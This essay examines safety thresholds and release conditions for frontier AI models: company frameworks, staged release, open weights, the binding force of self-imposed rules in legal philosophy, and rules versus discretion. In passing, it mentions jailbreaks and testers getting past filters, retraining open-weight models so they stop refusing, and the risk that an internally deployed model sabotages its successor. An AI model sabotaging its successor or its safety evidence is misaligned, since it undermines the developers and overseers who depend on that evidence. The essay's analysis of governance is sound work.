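# Contingent safety thresholds as conditions for releasing AI systems

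## What a release condition is

A release condition is a test that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must pass, or ought to pass, before its developer makes it available. Since 2023 about a dozen AI companies have published documents that link such tests to decisions about their models. Most concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The conditions began as promises by companies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. A condition may be binding, which means that a failed test rules out release, or optional, which means that the decision-maker weighs the failure against other reasons and can still release the model.

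Suppose a company has trained a new model that beats its predecessor at coding and mathematics, and must decide whether to release it on Thursday, as the sales team has promised customers. Under the company's published policy, a model that can give a beginner real help towards a biological weapon may be sold only behind a filter that outside testers cannot reliably get around. The new model can give that help, and the testers got past its filter twice in a week. The engineers think they can fix the filter in a month. A rival began selling a comparable model with a weaker filter in the spring.

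The model in this story is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The tests are evaluations, structured attempts to find out what a model can do or how well its protections work. The filter is a safeguard, a measure that lowers the chance of harm. Other safeguards include limits on who may use the model and protection against its theft. The published policy is a safety framework, and its rule about the filter is the release condition.

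People in the field use "threshold" in two senses. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer judges a model dangerous enough to need added protection. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept. A model can cross a capability threshold and still pass the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two steps in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first asks whether the model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer then asks whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The imagined model fails at the second step. That step is also less precise than the first, because developers lack the kind of accident statistics that nuclear engineers use, and their risk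 estimates are mostly qualitative.

A company can publish a safety framework that contains no release condition. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting a deployment in nine of them. The other three came from Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

### Stages of release

"Making available" covers several different acts, and developers can take back some of them much more easily than others.

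| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The development team, for tests | Nearly everything: it can stop the run or delete the model |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and automated systems | It can switch the model off, but the work the model has done remains |
| Limited release | Chosen testers, partners or vetted customers | It can withdraw access, but not what users have already obtained |
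| General release | Anyone, through an app or a programming interface | It can withdraw the model or correct it for everyone at once, with the same exception |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, on their own computers | It cannot recall the copies |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Users can also retrain an "open-weight" model, one whose weights are available to download, until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that a hosting site can deter casual users by taking down a download page, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety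 organisation Concordia AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional". A developer that keeps control of its model can rely partly on monitoring and rolling back a release, but one that gives the weights away has to address most risks before release. The framework therefore concludes that open-weight models should face extra scrutiny at a lower level of ability.

Weights can also get out without anyone deciding to release them. A thief who took the weights of a closed model could remove its safeguards, and would have no customers or reputation to lose. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. This is one reason release conditions usually come with security requirements. METR found measures to protect weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks.

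Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, can pose risks even though the model is not released to the public. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Such a model may help to train its successor, or to produce the evidence that its successor is safe. Sabotage by a model in this role is one of the dangers Anthropic plans for in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Switching the model off would not remove a flaw it had already introduced into its successor. Outsiders are also less likely to notice problems with internal use. When a public product misbehaves, users complain and the company often responds, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that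 internal use produces no such signals.

A condition that applies only on launch day comes late for some risks. The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that most of the definitions it studied could cover more than public or commercial release. Some developers have commitments that apply before release. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards during development for a model at the framework's highest capability level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly. This duty to report on a model already in use is weaker than a duty to pass a test before using it.

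### Three senses of "contingent"

Most release conditions are contingent, meaning they apply only if something else is true. They may depend on a fact about the model, rival companies or public officials, and each kind of fact raises different problems.

The most common release condition depends on what the model can do. It requires safeguard Y if the model can do X, so the developer may release the model if it cannot do X or if Y is in place. Frontier Model Forum members like this structure because it lets them prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared without adopting safeguards that today's models do not need. Its weakness is that if evaluators fail to elicit an ability the model has, the developer may release the model without the safeguard. It is also getting harder to establish that a model lacks an ability. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not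 crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. A cautious developer can apply the safeguard whenever it cannot rule out the ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers did this in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

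Other conditions depend on what competitors do, and the case for them rests on a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Under Google's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in June 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause was more specific. It allowed the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI confirmed that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, publicly disclosed the change and stayed more protective than the rival.

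Clauses of this type can either loosen or tighten a company's requirement. OpenAI's requirement loosens when a competitor is lax. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its competitor clauses since then tighten the requirement when competitors are behind or careful. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies in the situation that seems most likely, a close race with at least one careless competitor, although Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

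Conditions that depend on competitors' systems tend to measure marginal risk, the risk a system adds to that already posed by other available systems. The standard objection is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk 10% above its previous level, each increase looks modest, but the final risk is about 2.6 times the original. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats it as an unsolved problem. A fixed baseline avoids it, but holds a company to a standard that its rivals may ignore.

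A condition may also depend on officials having adopted it as their test. Capability and competition determine whether a condition applies to a given model, while official adoption determines whether it binds a company that would rather not follow it. The same condition about filters has the state's power behind it in a statute but not in a company policy. California's Senate Bill 53 combines the two. In the passage that METR reproduces, the legislature requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it defines its thresholds. The company therefore sets its own test but is legally required to keep to it.

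### Origins

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model on safety grounds. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but said OpenAI would publish only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, an approach it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that this left time between releases to study risks and benefits. OpenAI did not name in advance any result that would decide whether it would release the full model. It weighed factors such as ease of use, demand for beneficial uses and how soon others would build the same thing. When it published the full weights in November, it reported no strong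 evidence of misuse and cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. It took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. The increase over the medium-sized model, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large, so the argument for release depended heavily on which model was used for comparison. Because people could download each version, OpenAI could not reverse a release once it had made it.

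Developers began stating the test beforehand four years later. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from 19 September of that year, was the first company framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI also traces the Californian, New York and European rules partly to frameworks of this kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to AGORA's copy, they agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds.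 Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), had published none when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

Companies have been much quicker to publish safety frameworks than to make them precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had met them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading companies have fuller frameworks, but that some still lack numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who decides.

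### What the author of a condition must decide

Whoever wrote the imagined company's rule about the filter had already answered several questions, perhaps without noticing. The most basic is whether a failed test ends the discussion about Thursday or only gives the chief executive a strong reason to wait, and, if it ends the discussion, why the rule binds people who could ignore it. The author also had to decide whether to fix the bar in advance or judge each model afresh, which harms and wrongs count, and how much of each is tolerable. The rule needs evidence to show that a model has passed, and someone to read that evidence. Because no rule foresees everything, the author must also decide whether anyone may waive or rewrite it, and on what terms.

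A legislature can write a release condition into law, with penalties for breach. A government without a licensing law can still ask to examine a model before release, and companies may find it hard to refuse. In either case, someone must decide whether the company that built the model, an outside auditor or a public authority should apply the test. That choice depends a good deal on how well each has done so far.

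## What it takes for a condition to bind

The rule about the filter binds the imagined company if a failed test settles Thursday's decision. That depends on how people inside the company decide, so the rule can bind even if nobody outside could do anything about a breach. Judges likewise have a legal duty to apply the law although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* points out, there may be no provision for punishing them if they fail. A court fines people for breaking a duty they already had, so the fine cannot have created it. Whether a condition binds is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it, though a company in a hurry will give up an unenforceable condition more readily than one it could be taken to court for breaking.

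### From a stated aim to a statute

The same condition can have very different degrees of force. The policy Anthropic put into effect in July 2026 and its roadmap of safety goals together contain four of these degrees. Contracts and statutes are more binding.

| Form | Example | Who can object | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Anthropic will "work toward" regular outside review of its risk reports | Anyone, though it is hard to say what would count as a breach | Criticism |
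| Public goal | An in-house method of finding holes in its filters by January 2027 | Anyone who can compare the result with the goal | The company has to address the miss in a risk report |
| Commitment the maker may revise | Anthropic will keep up the safeguards it describes in a risk report, or report the change | Staff, and readers of the next report | The company has to explain itself |
| Rule that needs board approval to change | A risk report every three to six months | Staff, if the company breaks the rule; directors, if executives want to change it | An internal investigation; the board can refuse the change |
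| Contract | A developer's promise to a customer to keep a filter running | The customer | A court can award damages or sometimes order performance |
| Statute | California's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks | Public officials | Legal penalties |

A goal is stronger than an aim because outsiders can tell when a company has missed it. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building a method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). The method had to match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and then took it off the roadmap. Anthropic had chosen the goal, run the comparison and graded the result. If it had failed, critics could have pointed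 to the missed deadline, but Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

Requiring board approval adds a second decision-maker. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. How much this protects the policy depends on how independent the board and trustees are. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share structure that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board can still stop a chief executive from rewriting a rule overnight, but it is a weaker check than a veto held by outsiders.

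A contract gives someone other than the developer the power to waive a condition. If a developer has promised a hospital that a filter will stay on, only the hospital can release the developer from that promise, and a court can decide what the promise meant. But the people whom a biological weapon would kill are not parties to the contract, and a customer may be glad to waive a filter that interferes with its work. Under a statute, officials can act on behalf of those people, and the developer cannot amend the law.

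A company can also be legally liable for what it tells investors about its conditions. The State of AI, a commentary site, notes that this liability applies to the risks a company describes in a prospectus, but not to most of its public statements. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An investor who lost money through a false statement in the prospectus might sue over it, but the suit would not give anyone a right to stop a release.

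### Moral tests in law

Anthropic also promises to explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. That is partly a moral question, and courts have long applied rules that raise moral questions. The United States Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual punishment", and a judge cannot just look up whether a punishment is cruel. Legal philosophers disagree about whether the morality the judge consults instead is part of the law.

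Most of the argument takes place within legal positivism, the view that what counts as law depends on social facts, such as what a parliament enacted, and not on whether the law is any good. The nineteenth-century positivist John Austin, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* summarises, held that a rule is law if it is the command of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys no one. H.L.A. Hart (1907–1992) thought this was wrong about both commands and sovereigns. A law that enables people to marry does not command anyone to marry. And a legislature is more than a powerful group of people, because rules give it the right to make law.

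Hart traced those rules back to the rule of recognition, his term for the shared practice by which officials, especially judges, settle what counts as law. British judges, for example, treat what Parliament enacts as law. They share more than a habit, because they also use the rule as a standard for their own conduct and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Hart called this taking the internal point of view. A legal system exists when officials accept such rules and the population generally obeys the laws that the rules identify, even if ordinary people don't accept the rule of recognition or know of it.

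Hart's account leaves open whether officials can make morality one of the tests of law. Inclusive positivists think they can. Coleman (1982), in *Negative and Positive Positivism*, set out a version of positivism that requires only one conceivable legal system in which morality is not a test of law, so any actual system may include such a test. Waluchow (2001), in *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, describes the position as the view that a rule's validity, meaning whether it is part of the law at all, can but need not depend on its consistency with moral principles. American judges treat the constitution as law, and the constitution forbids cruel punishments, so a statute that imposes one is invalid because it is cruel. In a country whose officials recognised no such test, the same statute would be valid despite its cruelty.

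Joseph Raz (1939–2022) objected that law could not serve as an authority if people needed moral argument to identify it. An authority weighs people's reasons for and against an action for them and issues a directive. This is worthwhile if they do better by following the directive than by weighing the reasons themselves. For that to work, they have to be able to tell what the directive is without repeating the weighing, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) calls the identification condition. Suppose two business partners ask an arbitrator how to divide their profits, and the arbitrator tells them to divide the profits fairly. The partners still have to work out what division is fair, which is what they wanted the arbitrator to decide. Raz argued that because law claims authority, people must be able to identify it from its social sources alone.

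That makes Raz an exclusive positivist, and exclusive positivists need another account of the ban on cruelty. They say that the constitution requires judges to reason morally without making morality part of the law. Similarly, officials must do arithmetic to apply a tax act that charges 8% interest on late payments, but arithmetic does not become part of tax law, and no legislature could repeal it. Moral words also tend to acquire a legal meaning. Once a court has ruled that flogging is cruel, later judges can follow the ruling without reopening the moral question.

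Inclusive positivists answer that the reasons that decide whether a law is valid can differ from the reasons the law is meant to settle. A tax statute settles how much each person owes, and a judge can ask whether it discriminates unjustly without working out how much money the state needs. This answer is less convincing when the test is cruelty, because a sentencing law has to settle how much a punishment should hurt.

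Ronald Dworkin, positivism's best-known critic, thought both camps were wrong about where law comes from. In his view, the law is whatever follows from the interpretation that shows a community's legal practice in its best moral light. Moral principles are therefore always part of the law, whether or not officials have adopted them. Dworkin pointed out that judges in hard cases disagree even about which considerations are relevant, which is hard to explain if law rests on official agreement. Positivists reply that the higher courts hear an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Most law causes no argument, and judges who disagree about what an act of Parliament means still agree that it is law.

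Whichever camp is right, the American judge still has to decide whether the punishment is cruel. The dispute is more useful to people who draft rules. Even someone who rejects Raz's theory of law can accept that a rule that only restates the question leaves everyone to answer it again.

### A company in place of a legal system

Applying these philosophers' theories to a safety framework is an analogy, because none of them was writing about AI companies. Hart's theory is the easiest to apply, because it grounds law in what officials do, and a company has people who act rather like officials. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer approves development and deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". At least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board hears about those reports every quarter.

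If these people use the policy as their standard and criticise colleagues who cut corners, the company has something like a rule of recognition, and its release condition binds them much as a custom would. Written procedures cannot establish that they do this. How they argue under pressure would be better evidence. In the imagined company, the engineers who want to ship on Thursday are treating the condition as binding if they insist that the filter really passed, but not if they say that the test does not matter this time.

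The inclusive view also has a counterpart here, which is that a moral criterion is one of the company's release conditions only if the people who decide treat it as one. A release could therefore be unjust and still satisfy every condition the company has. Anthropic has taken on a moral criterion by promising to weigh risks against benefits, but Raz's objection applies to it, because the executives would have had to decide whether a release is worth the risk even with no policy. The rule about the filter gives them more guidance, because they can find out whether testers got past the filter without judging what the release is worth.

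Dworkin's theory is harder to apply to AI release conditions because it concerns when a state may use force against people, and a company that releases a model is not using force. Someone could still use his method to read an unclear policy in the way that best justifies having it, but the company would not have to accept that reading, because there is no independent court to impose it.

Hart compared two games to show what can go wrong when the person who applies a rule has the last word. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong because there is a scoring rule. In a game of "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, Hart accepted that judges make some law at the edges of existing rules, but denied that this turns adjudication into scorer's discretion.

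Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research falls between the two games. Under the policy, the threshold is met "if we determine" that models could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or that progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. This wording leaves the final decision to Anthropic. But the policy defines the speed-up as fitting at least two years of progress at the earlier pace into a single year, so others have something to check.

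METR used private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

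None of these readings triggered anything under the policy. Outsiders could dispute Anthropic's assessment and even give their own number, but only Anthropic's determination counted. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was still "evaluating the implications". Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

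The company can also change the rule for deciding whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date METR's judgement applies to. The July revision specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, however much AI contributed to it. That may well be the right reading, since Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration. But a court facing the same gap in a statute would have had to interpret the existing words, and the losing side could perhaps have appealed.

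A legislature can help make a developer's safety conditions binding. Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal theorist, described law as a chain of authority: a corporation's by-law is valid because the legislature gave the corporation power to make it. A voluntary safety policy has no such link to a legislature. California created something close to one when it required large developers to comply with the frameworks they write, which gives outsiders a say in whether the developers have complied.

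### Binding oneself

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself. The sovereign in John Austin's theory of law is in the same position, since it obeys no one. Constitutional states avoid the problem by dividing power, so that the body that makes a law is not the only one that can interpret it. Odysseus avoided it by having his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic, describes the company's scaling policy as a mast that it untied. The comparison is not quite exact, because Anthropic could change its own policy, whereas Odysseus could not untie himself.

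A company can restrain itself without being bound. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that its shares rose 15.9% on the day. The decision is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but it does not show that an earlier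 rule constrained the company, because Anthropic set the standard shortly before applying it and will itself judge whether it has met it.

A promise seems to offer a way out of Hobbes's argument, because people create the duty by their own act but only the recipient can release them from it. A promise needs no legal force to do this, which is presumably the idea behind the September 2026 White House accord. President Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But a company that publishes a policy and reserves the right to change it keeps the power to release itself. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and a "living document", and allows itself to publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. A company with the same amendment rule could have its board approve a weaker filter requirement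 on Thursday morning and release the model that afternoon without breaking any promise in the policy.

Still, even a revisable promise forbids the company to depart from the policy in secret, or to make a one-off exception and leave the rule in place. The company has to persuade the board, change the rule for later cases too, and list the change where critics will find it. The philosopher Scott Shapiro has suggested thinking of laws as plans, and the idea fits company policies rather well. People revise their plans all the time and are still guided by them, as long as it takes more than a momentary temptation to make them reconsider. This is a good defence of revisable commitments, but it supports only a duty to change the rule openly, not a duty to hold back the model.

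Other people's reliance on a policy might create that stronger duty. An engineer may take a job because of a company's published policy, a rival may adopt a similar one, and a legislator may conclude that no law is needed. If the company then weakens the policy, all three lose something, even if it never promised them anything individually. Reliance helps explain the anger in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where one reader objected that Anthropic had presented its earlier promise to pause as unconditional.

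The company's best answer is that it always said the policy could change, so nobody was entitled to count on more than that. GovAI adds, in the company's favour, that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments on paper that it will not follow. The company's answer is much weaker if it gained from people's reliance on the policy, for instance by using the policy to recruit staff or to argue against regulation. Even then, it might owe people fair warning or compensation rather than the pause itself. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for an engineer who took the wrong job, but it is not much use after the kind of catastrophe these conditions exist to prevent.

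The remaining requirement is that someone other than the developer who wrote the condition should judge whether it has been met, as Odysseus left his crew to decide when to untie him. Anthropic accepts this principle, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its current arrangements fall well short of this. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has complied with the policy's main procedures, but not the rest of the policy. Outside experts may review its risk reports and publish their disagreements, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers, but the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide what happens to the model.

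A separate judge can prevent a company from passing off an exception to its rule as an interpretation. If someone else had the power to rule that the filter failed, the imagined company would have to hold the model back on Thursday or change its policy in public. The judge could not stop the company from changing the rule, just as a court cannot stop a parliament from repealing a law. Insiders also know more than a separate judge, though a company can share its data. METR could assess the research threshold only because Anthropic did so, and the company then redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions.

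## Choosing between a fixed bar and case-by-case judgment

The imagined company wrote its rule about the filter before it had a model to apply it to. It could instead have promised to release only models that are acceptably safe, and left the executives to decide what that meant when each model was ready. A speed limit is a rule in this sense, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the difference is when the details are filled in. Lawmakers fill in the details of a rule before people act, whereas a court fills in the details of a standard afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to find the right answer in advance, but less work to apply each time. Rules therefore suit situations that are common and similar, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

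By that reasoning, frontier models should get a standard, because few companies release them and no two models are quite alike. But Kaplow was thinking of courts, where a judge gains nothing by finding that a driver's speed was reasonable. At an AI company, the people who would decide what "acceptably safe" means also want to launch the model soon.

### The case for a fixed bar

A rule can produce better results than discretion, even though someone with discretion can always do what the rule would have required. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a policymaker who makes the best choice at every moment can end up with a worse result overall, because other people anticipate those choices. Until then, according to Fischer (1988), discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule, because a central bank could adopt whatever policy the rule prescribed.

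One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams. People know that a government that always does what is best will build the dams, so they build the houses. If the government had been unable to build dams, nobody would have moved in. This problem arises even though the government is neither short-sighted nor selfish. Doing what is best at each moment gives the best overall result only if the later decision does not affect what people do earlier, or if what they do earlier makes no difference to the outcome.

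The imagined company is in much the same position. Its sales team promised customers a model on Thursday, presumably expecting the executives to approve the release, and the engineers may have left the filter until late for the same reason. With the model finished and customers waiting, releasing it may look like the best remaining option. If everyone had known that a failed filter would stop the release, the sales team would have named a later date and the engineers would have started sooner. Hubinger (2023) made a similar case for early safety frameworks in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing that a company that cannot build larger models until it can show they are safe has to move resources from scaling into the research needed to show this.

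This argument depends on people believing that the bar will not be weakened. If the board can weaken the filter rule overnight, the sales team will expect it to, so the argument is strong only for a bar that is slow or difficult to change.

A fixed bar also makes it easier for outsiders to check what a company has done. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) finds that specific rules are typically easier to verify than broad principles, and often cheaper to enforce. How much easier depends on the wording. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government guidance that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold, and reports that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. A bar worded like that is not much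 easier to check than a general promise to be careful. A policy that relies on flexibility and "strong arguments" is harder still to check. Zvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can also change the policy at any time.

The third argument for a fixed bar is that rivals can rely on it, but knowing that a competitor will wait does not always make a company wait too. A rival that mainly fears being left behind may match the company's restraint, but one that mainly wants the customers will use the extra month to win them. According to an early statement of the idea, quoted by a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, such commitments could be too hard to enforce for every company. Aviation avoids this problem because the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable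 frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The argument about rivals therefore supports a bar shared by all companies much better than one a company sets for itself.

### The case for discretion

A test measures a proxy for what its author cares about, so it can be passed without achieving the author's goal. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on rules for new technologies, gives an example from the Cold War. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so they would not count as being "in orbit". After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling there. Similarly,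 the imagined company's engineers could build a filter that blocks only the tricks its testers are known to use.

These cases show that rules can fail, but not that discretion would have worked better. In each, the rule was supposed to restrain the party that exploited the gap, so trusting that party's judgement would hardly have helped. In Nvidia's case, the Commerce Department closed the gap a year later with a new rule that took effect in less than a week. It is also difficult to use this argument to get a model released, because if a test misses some dangerous models, the company needs the power to hold back a model that has passed.

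Even a good test can go out of date. In 1991 the American government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers caught up, it raised the limit six times, to 85 billion in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept using the measure until 2006. AI companies revise their rules much faster. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

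Because the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with broad principles and probably move towards specific rules over time. This is the most developed argument for flexibility, and it assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives do not match the public interest. Regulators and third parties would therefore closely oversee how companies apply the principles, so a company that interprets its own principles without supervision is following only part of the proposal.

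A fixed bar can also block useful systems, though a less crude rule can avoid some of this problem. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers choose the responses in advance. Refusing all flood relief is a rule, and so is promising relief only after floods above a certain height. The imagined company could likewise have ruled that a failed filter stops general release but still allows sales to vetted laboratories. Discretion is still useful in cases nobody foresaw, and a new technology will produce some of them.

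The last argument is that if crossing a threshold means stopping for, say, a year, the people who interpret the evaluations have a reason to decide that the model falls just short. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy in February 2026, since the old one could have given a misleading picture of the risk. A company that explains away a bad result has secretly overridden the rule, which is worse than overriding it openly.

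One remedy is to make the consequences of crossing the threshold less severe. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish developers that use thresholds as tripwires, with outcomes such as "do not release", from those that use them as ladders, where each threshold triggers stronger safeguards. A company has less reason to hide that it has crossed a threshold if the result is stronger safeguards. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated research is consistent with this, because by then meeting the threshold no longer led to an automatic pause. But if the consequences are too mild, the threshold won't restrain anyone. The alternative is to keep the bar as it is and have someone with no stake in the launch interpret the results.

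### How good judgement has to be

A made-up example shows how accurate an override has to be. Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe. Releasing a safe model is worth 5, releasing an unsafe one costs 100, and holding a model back is worth nothing either way. The company has a test that fails 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, the results on average are:

| | Pass | Fail |
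|---|---|---|
| Safe models (90) | 72 | 18 false alarms |
| Unsafe models (10) | 2 | 8 true alarms |

If the company follows the test strictly, it gains 360 from the 72 safe models it releases and loses 200 from the two unsafe ones. That leaves 160, or 1.6 per model. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Policy | Value per model |
|---|---|
| Release everything | −5.5 |
| Release nothing | 0 |
| Follow the test strictly | 1.6 |
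| Override half of all failures at random | −1.95 |
| Override every false alarm and 5% of true alarms | 2.1 |

Random overrides do so badly because they add nine safe models, which gain 45, and four unsafe ones, which lose 400. To beat the strict rule, executives have to be about nine times as likely to override a false alarm as a true one. Overriding all 18 false alarms gains 90, while overriding all eight true alarms loses 800. Executives who override every false alarm therefore beat the rule only if they override fewer than 90/800, or about 11%, of the true alarms. If they recognise only half of the false alarms, the limit drops to under 6%.

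By the same numbers, a model that fails the test has a 31% chance of being unsafe (8 out of 26), and an override needs enough evidence to bring that chance below about 5%, where release becomes worthwhile. The engineers' confidence in their model is unlikely to lower it that far, since they would probably feel confident about many of the unsafe ones too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how other industries use limits on acceptable risk both directly and indirectly in high-stakes decisions. The company could use the 5% directly, by comparing it with an estimate of each model's risk, or indirectly, by using it to choose the test's pass mark.

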